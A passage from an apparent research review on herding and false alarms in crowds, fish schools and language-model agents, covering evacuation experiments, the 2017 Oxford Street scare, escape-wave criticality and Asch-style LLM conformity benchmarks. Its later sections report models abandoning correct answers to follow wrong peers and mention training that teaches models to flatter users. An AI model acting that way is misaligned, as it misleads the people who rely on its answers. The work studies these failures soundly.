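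Under low stress, the uninformed participants at first split about evenly between the two branches of the building. Under high stress, the great majority went the same way. Moussaïd and colleagues expected to find that stress had made people more imitative, so they measured how the probability of choosing a branch varied with the total movement of people in the corridor towards one side or the other. This response curve was S-shaped and much the same under both conditions. But density rose from under 2 people per square metre under low stress to as many as 5 under high stress, so each participant saw more people moving in one direction and was more likely to follow them.

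The similarity of the two curves is less certain than the change in density, because the statistical test showed only that they resembled each other more than random data would. But the result suggests that seeing more people move together does not necessarily mean they have a stronger tendency to copy. If imitation depends on the number of other people, the same rule can produce a divided crowd when that number is low and a herd when it is higher.

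People also followed the majority in a recent virtual fire. In *Analysis of pedestrian wayfinding under herd effect in VR fire evacuation*, Li and Liu (2025) put 162 people, mostly students, into a simulated library with two escape routes and 100 computer-controlled evacuees. When all 100 took one route, participants followed them 71 percent of the time. When 70 took one route and 30 the other, participants joined the majority 61 percent of the time. If real people arrived one after another and copied the majority this weakly, a 70:30 split would tend to shrink rather than grow, because newcomers would join the larger group less than 70 percent of the time. Simulated evacuees also cannot crush anyone, which may make following them more attractive. In *An investigation into the influence of context effects on crowd exit selection*, participants preferred to avoid an exit with a crowd near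 it.

All of these participants had instructions to get out. Their choices are therefore evidence of which way people flee, but little evidence of whether seeing others flee would have made them flee at all.

### The dispute over "panic" and "herding"

Helbing and colleagues list doing "what other people do" among the features of escape panic, and treat p as a measure of how much someone is panicking. Many social scientists reject this account. Aguirre (2025), in *Panic Flight in the Social Sciences of Disasters*, sees it as a return to the ideas of Gustave Le Bon, the nineteenth-century writer who thought people in crowds lose their individuality and ability to reason. Field studies of disasters mostly contradict that view.

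Aguirre describes research on the fire at the Beverly Hills Supper Club near Cincinnati in 1977, where 164 of the patrons in one large room died. People pushed, yelled and jumped over tables when they met locked doors, but even then most were orderly, and helping was more common than aggression. At the Station nightclub in Rhode Island in 2003, 100 of 465 people died in thick, toxic smoke. The state's chief medical officer said the bodies showed no marks of blows. People who had come in larger groups were more likely to die, probably because they stayed to look for one another. People who had come alone had the lowest death rate.

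Scientific American's *Crowd Control* (2010), by the psychologist Stephen Reicher, similarly describes people queuing and taking turns on the stairs of the World Trade Center in 2001. Reicher's team also collected accounts from more than 140 people present at the London bombings of 2005. Most of those they interviewed described a sense of togetherness with strangers, which the researchers attribute to a feeling of shared fate.

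There is some evidence of panic. Aguirre also cites a researcher who happened to be in the Tower of London when a bomb exploded there in 1974. He judged that 20 of the 80 people in the room acted in panic and another 20 in a confused manner. Survivors may also describe their own behavior too favorably. Still, the evidence against a general loss of reason is strong and comes from many different disasters.

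Modellers have conceded some points about panic and herding. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* puts "panic" in quotation marks, and *Evacuation Dynamics* (2008) calls panic and herding "conjectured" phenomena and notes that herding is hard to measure in human crowds. Aguirre reports that the modeller Wang defended the force equations in 2020, arguing that they describe people under stress and that the word "panic" is unnecessary. This seems right, since the equations do not require anyone to be irrational. But Wang also held that time pressure weakens reasoning and so makes people follow others. *Simulation of Crowd Egress with Environmental Stressors* (2022) repeats this idea. Aguirre doubts it, and the response curves of Moussaïd and colleagues do not support it.

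But orderly behaviour is no evidence against copying. Someone can wait politely in a queue that she joined only because everyone else did. Moussaïd and colleagues' participants imitated one another under both low and high stress, and at higher density they only had more people to imitate. This answers Aguirre's question of why they still speak of herding if density and not imitation was responsible. The experiments with hidden exits also found that uncertain people follow the majority, contrary to Aguirre's suggestion that people avoid it even when they are uncertain. The modellers are right that people use one another's movements to decide where to go, although "herding" is a poor name for irrationality, as the social scientists argue.

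### The Oxford Street false alarm

At about 16:35 on 24 November 2017, during the Black Friday rush hour, two men got into an altercation on a crowded platform at Oxford Circus station in London. Some people thought they heard gunshots, someone pressed an emergency button, and an announcement told everyone to leave the station. By 16:38 the police were receiving reports of gunfire. Armed officers arrived within a minute and treated the incident as possible terrorism.

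Crowds poured out of the station's eight exits, some running and some walking. People in the street saw them and ran too. Shops took in those who wanted shelter and locked their doors, while police ordered people indoors or out of the area. As people got further away they slowed to a walk, then ran again at the next sudden noise, so the flight moved through the streets in waves. It reached Marble Arch, 0.8 miles away. Some people ran towards Oxford Circus by mistake, and others hid in basements for hours. The police received about 600 reports of gunshots, found no sign of any, and ended their response at 18:04. Sixteen people needed medical attention.

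In *Explaining a Collective False Alarm* (2024), Barr, Drury and colleagues reconstructed the event from 59 news articles, 34 videos, 57 social media posts and interviews with 39 people who were there. Only four of the 39 said they had heard what they took for gunshots. For 20 interviewees, the first sign of anything unusual was people running, and 30 saw or heard fear in others. One woman noticed the terror on a runner's face, wondered what the runner was fleeing, and turned and ran too without finding out. Another said she would have been "crazy to ignore" a crowd of screaming people running towards her.

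Barr and colleagues argue that people inferred danger from others' fear, rather than catching fear by mere exposure, as the old idea of "contagion" implies. Several interviewees hesitated, asked what was happening or waited until they had seen more than one group run. Twenty-five saw police officers, and many took the officers' weapons and vehicles as confirmation of an attack, but they did not imitate the police. Five high-profile terrorist incidents in Britain that year made the inference plausible, and 26 of the 39 interviewees brought up recent attacks without being asked. In terms of Granovetter's model, the news had lowered many people's thresholds at once.

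Running was also reasonable. If staying put during an attack is a hundred times as bad as running when there is none, running is the better choice as soon as the chance of an attack exceeds 1 percent. Anyone who follows that rule will flee many times without cause, as animals do.

The interviews took place more than four years after the event, with volunteers who had reason to want to appear sensible. Barr and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the accounts often matched the timeline they had built from other sources. A response curve cannot be estimated from the interviews, because nobody knows how many people saw the same runners and carried on shopping. The interviews are still strong evidence that the flight spread beyond the station through copying, since most of those who fled had not heard the noise.

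Copying was not the only cause, however. The announcement sent people out of the station together whether or not they saw anyone run, and the police directed others. Reports of gunfire also brought armed police, whose presence persuaded more people that there was a gunman. Each new sign seemed to confirm the last, although they all stemmed from the same scuffle.

Barr and colleagues cite an earlier count of 126 false alarms of this type in Great Britain between 2010 and 2019. Fewer than half involved reports of pushing, trampling or other competitive behaviour. In Turin in June 2017, however, a crowd mistook the sound of pepper spray for gunshots and fled, leaving three people dead and more than a thousand injured.

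### Agents without bodies

Software agents do not jam in doorways, so the friction behind the faster-is-slower effect has no direct counterpart among them, although they can flood a shared job queue. Haghani and Sarvi's participants avoided a busy exit because they could see it and had another one, and we can't assume that agents will do the same. An agent that can compare the waiting times of two services may avoid the busier one, but an agent that sees only which service others have picked is like a person who can't see the exit. In a bank run, depositors have nowhere else to withdraw their money, so a crowd gives them a reason to hurry.

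Moussaïd and colleagues' finding is easier to transfer to AI agents because it concerns what individuals see. If agents respond to the number of peers that have left, rather than to the share as in Watts's model, a dashboard that shows 500 peers instead of five could produce more herding even if the agents themselves don't change.

Like a shopper who sees people run past, an agent that finds its peers' tasks abandoned can see that they left but not why. A recent warning in every agent's instructions could lower all their thresholds together. The agent may be able to check the facts faster than a frightened pedestrian, by reading logs or asking the agents that left, but their answers will help little if they too were only following others. Distance protects agents less than it protects people. Three of the people whom Barr and colleagues interviewed were already inside shops, did not see the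 crowd run and so did not join it. On a shared message board, every agent that reads the posts can see the flight at once.

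## How animal groups decide to flee

The evacuation experiments left open whether seeing others flee makes an individual flee. Studies of animals can address this question because biologists can film a whole school of fish, work out what each fish could see, and record which ones bolted.

### Moving together without a leader

Helbing and colleagues' simulated people combined a direction of their own with the average direction of their neighbours. An earlier model keeps only the average. Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues (1995), in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, scattered particles over a square, all moving at the same speed in random directions. At every step, each particle takes the average direction of all particles within a fixed radius, including itself, and adds a random error:

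new direction = average direction within the radius + random angle between −η/2 and η/2

The quantity η is the amount of noise. Vicsek and colleagues measured order by adding up all the velocities as arrows and dividing the length of the result by the length it would have if every arrow pointed the same way. This gives roughly 0 for a disordered swarm and 1 for a swarm whose members all move in the same direction.

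The simulations used between 40 and 10,000 particles. In one series, an even spread would have put only about 1.3 others within each particle's radius. A common direction still emerged once the noise η fell below about 2.9 radians, which allows random errors of up to 83 degrees to either side. Individuals can therefore end up moving together even if they copy only their immediate neighbours and do so inaccurately. Raising the density while keeping the noise constant also produced order.

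Vicsek and colleagues concluded that order grows gradually from zero as noise falls. Grégoire and Chaté later simulated many more particles and found an abrupt jump. *Phase transitions in swarming systems* (2009) reviews the resulting debate. The type of change, gradual or abrupt, affects whether there would be any statistical warning of it.

Vicsek's particles have no information about where to go. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, gave some individuals that information. In their simulation, each individual turns away from anyone who is too close. If nobody is, it moves towards the neighbours within a certain range and aligns with them. An informed individual also has a preferred direction, to which it gives the weight ω:

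direction = Norm[(social direction) + ω · (preferred direction)]

An informed animal combines its preferred direction, weighted by ω, with the direction its neighbours pull it. If its neighbours pull it north and it prefers east, it heads 27 degrees east of north when ω is 0.5 and 45 degrees when ω is 1. The other animals have no preferred direction and can't tell which ones are informed.

Larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed members to travel accurately. In groups of 50, the weight ω mattered most when five individuals were informed. A higher ω then made the group more accurate but also more likely to split. In groups of 100, Couzin and colleagues gave two informed factions different preferred directions. With five members in each faction, the group compromised if the two directions were similar and chose one at random if they were far apart. With six members in one faction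 and five in the other, and directions far enough apart, the group took the direction preferred by the six, although the other 89 members had no preference and no member could count the factions.

Real groups also follow small minorities. Couzin and colleagues cite evidence that about 5 percent of a honeybee swarm can guide it to a new nest. In *Initiation and spread of escape waves within animal groups*, Herbert-Read, Buhl and colleagues (2015) startled schools of fish with a simulated attack and found that the small percentage of fish that detected the danger set off the escape wave.

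The minority may be wrong. When each member of one faction misjudged its direction by a random amount, the simulated group tended to follow the more accurate faction. Random errors partly cancel out, so an inaccurate faction pulls less strongly. But a faction whose members all made the same error, as AI agents built on one model might, would pull as strongly as a correct one.

### Which startles spread

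An escape wave after an attack doesn't prove that fish copy each other. The sound of an object hitting the water reaches every fish almost at once, but fish further away take longer to react, so the response looks like a wave passing from fish to fish even if each reacts only to the sound. One solution is to control which animals can perceive the threat, as *Flash Expansion Threshold in Whirligig Swarms* did by mixing sighted and unsighted beetles. *Revealing the hidden networks of interaction in mobile animal groups* (Rosenthal, Twomey and colleagues, 2015) instead studied startles that had no apparent cause, so copying likely explains any further startles that followed.

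Rosenthal and colleagues filmed golden shiners, a small North American freshwater fish, in groups of about 150 in a shallow tank. A shiner bolts for no visible reason about once every 3.3 hours, and other fish sometimes follow. The wave of startled fish travels about twice as fast as any shiner can swim. The researchers analysed 138 of these events, using a computer to reconstruct each fish's view just before the first startle, based on its posture and eye position.

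The researchers then looked for what best predicted which fish would respond first. The two best predictors were the distance to the fish that startled and that fish's rank among all visible neighbours by apparent size. In the fitted formula, a startled fish ranked ten places lower has about 70 percent lower odds of triggering a response at the same distance. Calm neighbours that appear larger seem to make the observer less likely to respond.

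They used the resulting network, with an estimated probability on every link, to predict how far a startle would spread. Startles tended to spread further when the first fish's neighbours had strong links to one another. In an ordinary epidemic, such links add little to the spread because they lead to individuals who are already exposed. Among the shiners, they reinforce the alarm, because once one neighbour bolts, the others have seen two fish bolt instead of one. This supports the earlier suspicion that a few early movers could get a whole team of agents to follow if the agents all watch one another.

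Rosenthal and colleagues also simulated three imitation rules on the same networks. A fish's response depended only on its link to a single startled fish, on the number of its visible neighbours that had startled, or on the share that had. The rule based on the share fitted best, so one bolting fish is a stronger alarm to a fish at the edge of the school that sees ten others than to a fish in the middle that sees thirty. Fish near the front and sides were both the most influential and the easiest to influence.

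These predictions are for averages, and the size of any one cascade still depends partly on chance. They also come from the recordings used to build the network. But in later experiments on the same species, the same two measures best predicted the first response.

### Closer together, but no more imitative

Those later experiments tested how fish behave when they have reason to be afraid. In *Individual and collective encoding of risk in animal groups*, Sosna, Twomey and colleagues (2019) put 40 golden shiners at a time in a tank and, after an hour, sprayed either water or Schreckstoff on the surface. Schreckstoff escapes from injured fish skin, which suggests that a predator has just caught something nearby.

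After the first exposure to the spray, the typical distance between a fish and its nearest neighbour fell by about 2 centimetres. The fish startled more often, and each startle spread to about one more fish on average. The fish might have become more sensitive to one another, or the tighter spacing might have strengthened the signals they received. Sosna and colleagues estimated how likely a fish was to respond to a startle at a given distance and visual rank, and found no detectable change after the spray. In their simulations, the change in spacing was enough to produce the larger cascades, but a change in responsiveness alone was not.

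By the third exposure, the fish had grown used to the substance and no longer moved closer together. They still startled more often than before the spray, but their startles did not spread any further.

Moussaïd and colleagues found the same pattern in their virtual building, where stress packed people together but barely changed their response curve. In both cases, a change in what individuals could see made the group more prone to herd. The fish evidence is stronger because of the third exposure, but there were only 46 first responses before the spray and 108 after it, so a small change in sensitivity could have gone unnoticed.

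Other fish do seem to change how they interact. The physics laboratory LPT Toulouse (2025) reports that stressed fish in large groups adjust how strongly they attract one another and how strongly they align. *Collective order and group structure of shoaling fish* cites evidence that alarm cues altered the interaction rules of X-ray tetras. These results concern how fish swim together, not how startles spread, so they don't contradict Sosna and colleagues. But they make it unsafe to assume that fear never changes how fish copy one another.

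### How far the schools are from a tipping point

In physics, a critical point is the boundary between a state in which disturbances die out and one in which they spread through the whole system. For startles, it lies where the reproduction number R is 1. According to the "criticality hypothesis", living systems benefit from operating near such a point because they are most sensitive there to small differences in what they detect.

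Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021), in *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish*, tested this using recordings of Sosna's shiners. On a computer, they moved the fish in each recorded school closer together or further apart, recalculated who could see whom, and simulated how a startle would spread. In the simulation, a fish bolts when the alarm signals it has received in the past second, divided by the number of neighbours it can see, exceed its threshold.

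The researchers measured sensitivity as the difference between the share of the school that responds to two simultaneous startles and the share that responds to one. Hardly any fish respond in either case when the school is far below the critical point, and nearly all respond when it is far above. The difference is greatest in between, where a school could ignore one nervous fish but react to two.

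| | Before the alarm substance | After it | Near the critical point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical distance to nearest neighbour, in body lengths | 1.23 | 0.68 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Extra share of the school that responds to a second startle | 3.5% | 5.8% | about 20% |

The shiners were below the critical point in both conditions, though closer to it when alarmed. They could hardly have crossed it by crowding together, because about 0.3 body lengths apart is as close as they can get. They would have crossed it if their individual thresholds had been lower.

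To explain why fish pass up so much sensitivity, Poel and colleagues weighed the harm of fleeing from nothing against the harm of failing to flee from a predator. They represented a false alarm as one random startle, and a real attack as startles by a tenth of the fish that could see the predator. In a safe or confusing environment, a fish did best in a loose school, about two body lengths from its nearest neighbour, where it had a good view of its surroundings and others rarely disturbed it. In a dangerous environment, it did best in a school near the critical point or even beyond it. A school at the critical point is especially good at distinguishing one startle from two, but this helped only at intermediate levels of risk.

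The shiners were bred in captivity, in small groups, with no predator present, and the densest schools existed only in the simulation. Wild shoals may behave differently. Sulphur mollies in a Mexican pond gather by the hundreds of thousands, and birds attack them constantly. Diving waves of all sizes pass through these shoals, and the model that best fits the waves is close to a critical point. *Statistical Physics of Fish Collective Motion* (2026) describes turns that spread through fish schools in a way consistent with near-critical behaviour. The hypothesis may hold for some species and some kinds of movement, but the shiners show that it isn't a general rule.

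### What a quorum prevents and what it costs

Group members can also limit false alarms by waiting for more than one other to act. Ward, Krause and Sumpter (2012), in *Quorum Decision-Making in Foraging Fish Shoals*, define a quorum response as a steep rise in the probability that an individual does something once a threshold number of group mates are doing it. They had earlier reported this pattern in three-spined sticklebacks facing a simulated predator. In the 2012 study, sticklebacks also used a quorum when following others to a food patch and when leaving it.

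The rate of spontaneous startles among shiners suggests how much difference a quorum can make. If each of 150 fish bolts for no reason once every 3.3 hours, independently of the others, one of them bolts every 79 seconds on average. Suppose the whole school flees as soon as a given number of fish have bolted within the same second. Suppose also that when a predator appears, ten fish can see it, and each takes five seconds on average to notice it and bolt.

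| Quorum | Average time between false alarms | Average time until that many fish have noticed a predator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 seconds | 0.5 seconds |
| 2 | 1.8 hours | 1.1 seconds |
| 3 | 12 days | 1.7 seconds |

Raising the quorum from one to two makes false alarms about 80 times rarer but delays flight by a little over half a second. The true delay is slightly longer, since the fish that notice must also bolt within a second of each other. Half a second can be long for prey. *Intraflock variation in the speed of escape-flight response on attack* found that when sparrowhawks attacked redshanks, a wading bird, most birds in a flock flew within 0.25 seconds. If only two fish can see the predator, the group will usually not reach a quorum of three before the predator strikes.

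Having more observers shortens the delay. If thirty fish can see the predator, the third fish to notice it does so after about half a second, as soon as the first fish would in a group of ten. *Motion cues tune social influence in shoaling fish* cites evidence that larger shoals decide both faster and more accurately when a predator threatens them.

All of this depends on the false startles being independent. If a ripple on the water frightens three fish at once, a quorum of three does not stop the group from fleeing. The same would apply to a quorum of agents that all misread the same log entry.

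A quorum can also keep animals in danger. *Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members* describes shoals in which some fish carried a tapeworm that makes its host take more risks. After a simulated bird attack, healthy fish behaved more like the infected fish when the infected fish outnumbered them, and this effect rose steeply with the number infected. The healthy fish were herding by the definition used here, although they copied a failure to flee.

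But a steep response curve doesn't establish that an animal is counting others. *A model comparison reveals dynamic social information drives the movements* warns that many ways of following cues produce similar curves. This may not matter much for forecasting a cascade if the curve stays the same when conditions change.

### How often animals flee for nothing

In the wild, false alarms often make up a large proportion of all alarms, according to field studies that Rosenthal and colleagues cite, including work on greylag geese and sandpipers. Animals also cannot easily tell false alarms from real ones. Shiners responded to a spontaneous startle in the same way as to one that experimenters had provoked with a real stimulus.

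The proportion of false alarms alone is a poor measure of how well a group judges danger. If a hawk attacks a flock once a day and the flock also flees for nothing four times a day, 80 percent of its flights are false alarms. If the hawk comes only once every ten days and the flock still flees for nothing four times a day, the figure is 98 percent. A group of AI agents that rarely faces a real emergency would also have mostly false alarms, even with a good alarm rule.

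Whether so many false alarms are worthwhile depends on what animals lose by responding to them. Under standard escape theory, an animal should leave when the risk of staying equals the loss from leaving. In *Birds Flush Early and Avoid the Rush*, Samia and Blumstein (2015) tested a theory that also counts the burden of watching an approaching predator, which an animal can avoid by leaving soon after it notices one. The theory explained the behaviour of 79 percent of the 178 bird species they studied. An AI agent that verifies every alarm likewise spends time and computation on checking.

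Some animals pause before fleeing. Quinn and Cresswell, in *Escape response delays in wintering redshank, Tringa totanus, flocks*, give two compatible explanations for this delay in redshanks. The birds may need time to perceive the threat, or they may benefit from waiting because it spares them needless flights. Cresswell, Butler and colleagues (2009), in *Very short delays prior to escape from potential predators may function efficiently*, suggest that animals can use even very brief delays to assess the risk.

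Reef fish also limit the spread of false alarms by continually adjusting their sensitivity to one another's movements. Fahimipour, Gil and colleagues (2023), in *Wild animals suppress the spread of socially transmitted misinformation*, reconstructed what wild fish on coral reefs saw before they fled or stayed. The data include 42 half-hour recordings of feeding areas that nobody had disturbed, so escapes there were likely to be false alarms. The fish's adjustments kept false alarms from spreading widely even when the number of misleading cues varied. A fixed quorum can't adjust in this way, so whoever sets it must guess in advance how common misleading cues will be.

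### Has evolution tuned animal groups?

One could argue that natural selection has given animal groups roughly the right balance between missed threats and false alarms, and that no similar process has done this for populations of AI agents. If so, we could infer little about agents from the relative stability of fish schools.

Breeding experiments show that selection can change how groups escape. Researchers bred guppies for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain, and tested them in groups of eight in a Y-shaped maze with a model predator in one arm. According to *Collective decision-making under predator threat is faster in guppy shoals*, these guppies reached the safe arm in 50 seconds on average, compared with 75 seconds for guppies bred for a smaller telencephalon. The two groups chose the safe arm about equally often. *Evolution of schooling drives changes in neuroanatomy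 and motion characteristics* reports that guppies bred to swim in closer alignment also moved differently near a model predator than ordinary guppies did.

That breeders can change a trait doesn't show that natural selection has optimized it. Poel and colleagues can reproduce the shiners' actual spacing as the optimum, but only by choosing suitable values for the predator's distance and how far a fish can see, so their result is compatible with fine-tuning but doesn't test it. They also caution that what is best for a group may not survive selection on individuals. A nervous fish benefits from its own early escape, while much of the harm from its false alarms falls on the rest of the school. Banerjee's herd externality arises similarly, because individuals have no reason to consider how their choices affect those who choose after them.

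Selection also doesn't explain everything the fish do. The shiners stopped bunching up by their third exposure to the alarm substance, so they were learning within one lifetime. Software could be designed to learn in a similar way.

The claim that nothing has tuned agents is also too strong, because developers train language models and correct bad behaviour when they find it. But unless they train or test agents in groups, this gives little assurance about R, which depends on both the agent and how many peers it can see.

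Selection has probably ruled out the extremes, because schools that fled from everything, or from nothing, would have left few descendants. An operator, by contrast, can start ten thousand AI agents in an arrangement that has never faced a false alarm. Shiners also have a safeguard that does not depend on fine-tuning, because their bodies stop them from packing tightly enough to cross the critical point. Software agents have no such limit on how closely they can watch each other.

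## How one language model responds to what its peers did

An experimenter can write the peers' behaviour into a language model's prompt and measure how the model's answers change, whereas biologists had to infer the shiners' imitation rule from film.

### The experiment and what it leaves out

Most of these experiments adapt a design that the psychologist Solomon Asch used in the 1950s. He asked people which of three lines matched a fourth in length, after several of his helpers had named the same wrong line. Participants repeated the wrong answer about 32 percent of the time, but only about 5.5 percent when one helper gave the right answer.

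In the version for language models, the experimenter asks the model a question, then asks it again with a list of answers that other participants supposedly gave. If the model drops its own answer for theirs, psychologists call this conformity. Under the definition used here it is herding, because the model's own information led to a different answer.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested 12 models on nine tasks, using only questions each model had answered correctly alone. Seven peers then all gave the same wrong answer. When the models had to reply without explaining themselves, they switched to that answer 13.3 percent of the time. The smallest model switched 40.8 percent of the time, and no other model exceeded 16.9 percent.

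The model and the question stay the same, so a common cause cannot explain why the model switches its answer. But the experimenter fixes the peers' answers in advance, so the model's answer never reaches another agent and no cascade can build up. Most of the tasks are also quiz questions, in which no agent loses money by answering last.

### An early benchmark

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, introduced BenchForm, a set of 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, and tried it on 11 models. It has five protocols. In the "Raw" protocol the model answers alone, and in the others six peers answer first. Two of these also include earlier rounds, which give the peers a record of being right or wrong. The results for two of the larger models were:

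| Protocol | Peers' earlier answers | Peers' answers now | What the figures count | Llama3-70B | Qwen2-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Guidance | none | right | wrong answers corrected | 35.9% | 56.1% |
| Wrong Guidance | none | wrong | right answers lost | 14.7% | 28.9% |
| Trust | right | wrong | right answers lost | 44.4% | 30.5% |
| Doubt | wrong | right | right answers lost | 69.9% | 30.0% |

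A good record tripled the peers' power to mislead Llama3-70B but made little difference to Qwen2-72B. Weng and colleagues also count the losses in the Doubt condition as conformity, which is misleading because the peers there give the right answer and the model moves away from it. The error therefore doesn't come from copying the peers' answer.

Another weakness of their conformity rate is that it counts every change from a right answer to a wrong one, even when the new answer differs from the peers'. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) separates changes to the peers' answer from other changes. When four peers all gave the same wrong answer to a question from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, 83.6 percent of the answer changes across 23 models were to the peers' option, so about one change in six was not copying.

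### Which answers models follow, and in what format

The answer a peer gives strongly affects whether a model changes its own. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) worked mainly with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They measured the probability it gave to each option, then presented it with a single invented peer who had chosen one of them. The model changed its answer in 48 percent of cases when the peer chose the option it had ranked second, and in 29 percent when the peer chose the one it had ranked last. It changed most often when it had been unsure of its own answer.

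Cho and colleagues describe this as a gap between the model's confidence in itself and the confidence it perceives in its peer. But they measure "perceived confidence" as the probability the model gave to the peer's answer, so the result shows that models switch more readily to answers they already found plausible. Sounding confident may even make a peer less persuasive. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* reports that stating a reason made a peer more persuasive, but asserting confidence did not.

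Cho and colleagues also presented larger groups of peers in five formats. When the prompt gave only counts or percentages, the model rarely changed its answer if more peers agreed with it than disagreed, and changed it much more often otherwise. When the prompt listed the peers by name or one at a time, the balance mattered less, and the model mostly kept its answer once three peers agreed with it. Adding reasons raised the rate of changed answers on factual questions from about 22 to 30 percent. Naming the dissenters first also raised the rate, although the information was the same. How an agent imitates its peers therefore depends partly on the dashboard or message board through which it sees them.

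A peer's history also affects how a model responds. Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, built KAIROS, a simulated quiz contest with 3,000 test questions, and ran it on five open models. They varied a model's trust in its peers by scripting how often those peers had agreed with it in earlier rounds. When peers proposed the most tempting wrong option, Qwen2.5-14B kept its right answer 67.5 percent of the time if they had never agreed with it before, and 54.0 percent if they always had. Trust also made it slightly more likely to accept a correction. In a monoculture, however, past agreement is a poor sign that a peer is reliable.

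### Number and share

Watts's model left open whether agents respond to the number of peers that have acted or to their share. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026), in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, asked 12 open models that can read images to choose between two options, such as which of two squares matched a third in colour. They used only images that the model got right every time when alone. As the number of peers giving the wrong answer rose to ten, most models made steadily more errors, and some were wrong almost every time. For a few of the larger models, errors levelled off after three or four peers, as they do for people.

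Qwen2.5 32B, the model Bellina and colleagues studied most closely, conformed to its peers' wrong answers much less often when a fifth of the peers were correct, and almost never when half were. The model therefore seems to respond to the share of peers who are wrong.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, varied the number of peers but kept them unanimous. They had six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google fill a blank in ten sentences, 100 times each, to measure how often each model used each word. They then gave the model a choice that included its most frequent word and a less frequent one, and told it that every other participant had chosen the less frequent one. One participant raised that word's share of the answers by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49, with nearly all of the increase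 coming from the first five.

The number of peers an agent sees and the share of them that have acted therefore both matter. Showing an agent more peers should make it more likely to follow a crowd that is already unanimous, but may make it less likely to join a cascade early on, when most of the peers it sees have not yet acted.

A single dissenter helps a model resist a wrong majority less reliably than one did for people in Asch's experiments. In the tests on 23 models, one correct peer lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU and by 16 on a set of short factual questions. But Soffer and colleagues found no benefit from a correct peer who carried the same group label as the majority, and in BenchForm a lone dissenter made Qwen2-72B more likely to adopt trusted peers' wrong answers.

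### Are models easier to mislead than to correct?

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, conclude that peers mislead language models much more easily than they correct them. They tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 questions, with six simulated peers. In the baseline condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. Models abandoned 15.6 percent of their right answers in the baseline and 62.9 percent when all six peers gave the same wrong answer, an increase of 47 points. Models corrected 32.7 percent of their wrong answers in the baseline and 51.5 percent when all six peers were right, an increase of only 19 points.

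However, this baseline exaggerates the difference because its most common answer is already the right one, which protects models that start out right and helps those that start out wrong. Among the unanimous groups alone, the figures are 62.9 and 51.5 percent. Part of the remaining difference may arise because the questions a model gets wrong alone are probably harder.

Individual models also varied widely around the averages. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost regardless of whether the group was right, giving up 95.5 percent of its own right answers and correcting 98.2 percent of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B gave up 18.4 percent of its right answers and corrected 5.0 percent of its wrong ones.

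Even if the two rates were equal, peers could still do harm. Song and colleagues write the change in accuracy as

change = (share wrong at first) × (share of those corrected) − (share right at first) × (share of those lost)

A model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly on its own has four times as many right answers as wrong ones. If its peers mislead it into changing 10 percent of its right answers, they must also correct 40 percent of its wrong ones to keep its accuracy at 80 percent.

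Wrong peers also make errors more alike. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, 56.8 percent of answers that were already wrong switched to the wrong answer the peers agreed on. A later agent taking a vote would see a larger and more convincing majority for that answer.

### Why models conform

Conforming to a wrong majority is not in itself a sign of bad reasoning, because a model may be drawing sensible inferences from others' answers. Suppose a model is 95 percent sure of its answer to a two-option question, or odds of 19 to 1. Seven independent peers, each right 70 percent of the time, all choose the other option. Their answers together favor that option by about 376 to 1, so the model should switch. If the peers are copies that all make the same mistake, they count as only one peer, with odds of 7 to 3, and the model should keep its answer.

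Several results fit this explanation. Bellina and colleagues found that conformity rose almost in step with task difficulty. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), five of six models conformed more when told that their peers had additional information.

Other results don't fit the behaviour of a good reasoner, which would not care about the order in which it reads the same answers or whether anyone will see its own. Most of the models that Bellina and colleagues tested conformed more when the prompt said that other participants would see their answer. Soffer and colleagues told models that they belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled the peers who gave wrong answers "Group Green". Conformity fell from 13.3 to 4.2 percent, although the colours gave no information about who was reliable.

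Another explanation is that training has made models agreeable, since human raters tend to reward answers that agree with them, which can teach a model to flatter its user. Soffer and colleagues doubt that this accounts for conformity to peers, because a model gains nothing from a peer's approval. They add that a model trained to please people should follow human majorities most closely, but theirs conformed more to peers labelled as AI assistants (17.4 percent) than to peers labelled as human (11.8 percent). Bellina and colleagues instead found less conformity to "chatbots" than to ordinary participants. The wording may explain the disagreement, since Soffer's prompt described the AI peers as "like you". A better test would compare the same model before and after training on human ratings, but Soffer's team used only models that had already been through it.

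Explicit instructions to get along also make models conform more. In the group conversations of *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), removing the goal of fitting in lowered conformity by an average of 14 points across eight models but did not eliminate it.

The simplest explanation is that a language model continues patterns in its input, so after seven lines ending in "C" it is more likely to produce another "C". The even split in Bellina and colleagues' experiment does not rule out an artefact of the prompt, though they argue that it does. Equal numbers of A and B would pull equally in both directions even on a model that only continued patterns. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment is better evidence, because the model's choices did not shift at all when all ten participants chose a word far in meaning from its favourite. Repetition alone was therefore not enough to change the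 model's choices, at least for recent models.

Qu and colleagues found that models changed 25.3 percent of their answers even when six peers said only that they were unsure. Part of the apparent peer influence may therefore come from asking the same question twice.

A model's own explanation is not enough to establish why it changed its answer. When Weng and colleagues asked two models about answers they had changed after seeing their peers' responses, Llama3-70B acknowledged being influenced in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260.

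Models seem to use peers' answers mainly as evidence, but weigh them by social cues that a careful reasoner would ignore. Human writing is full of people who trust insiders and worry about who is watching. One conjecture is that training on it could have produced these habits even without any training in agreeableness.

### Stronger models and visible reasoning

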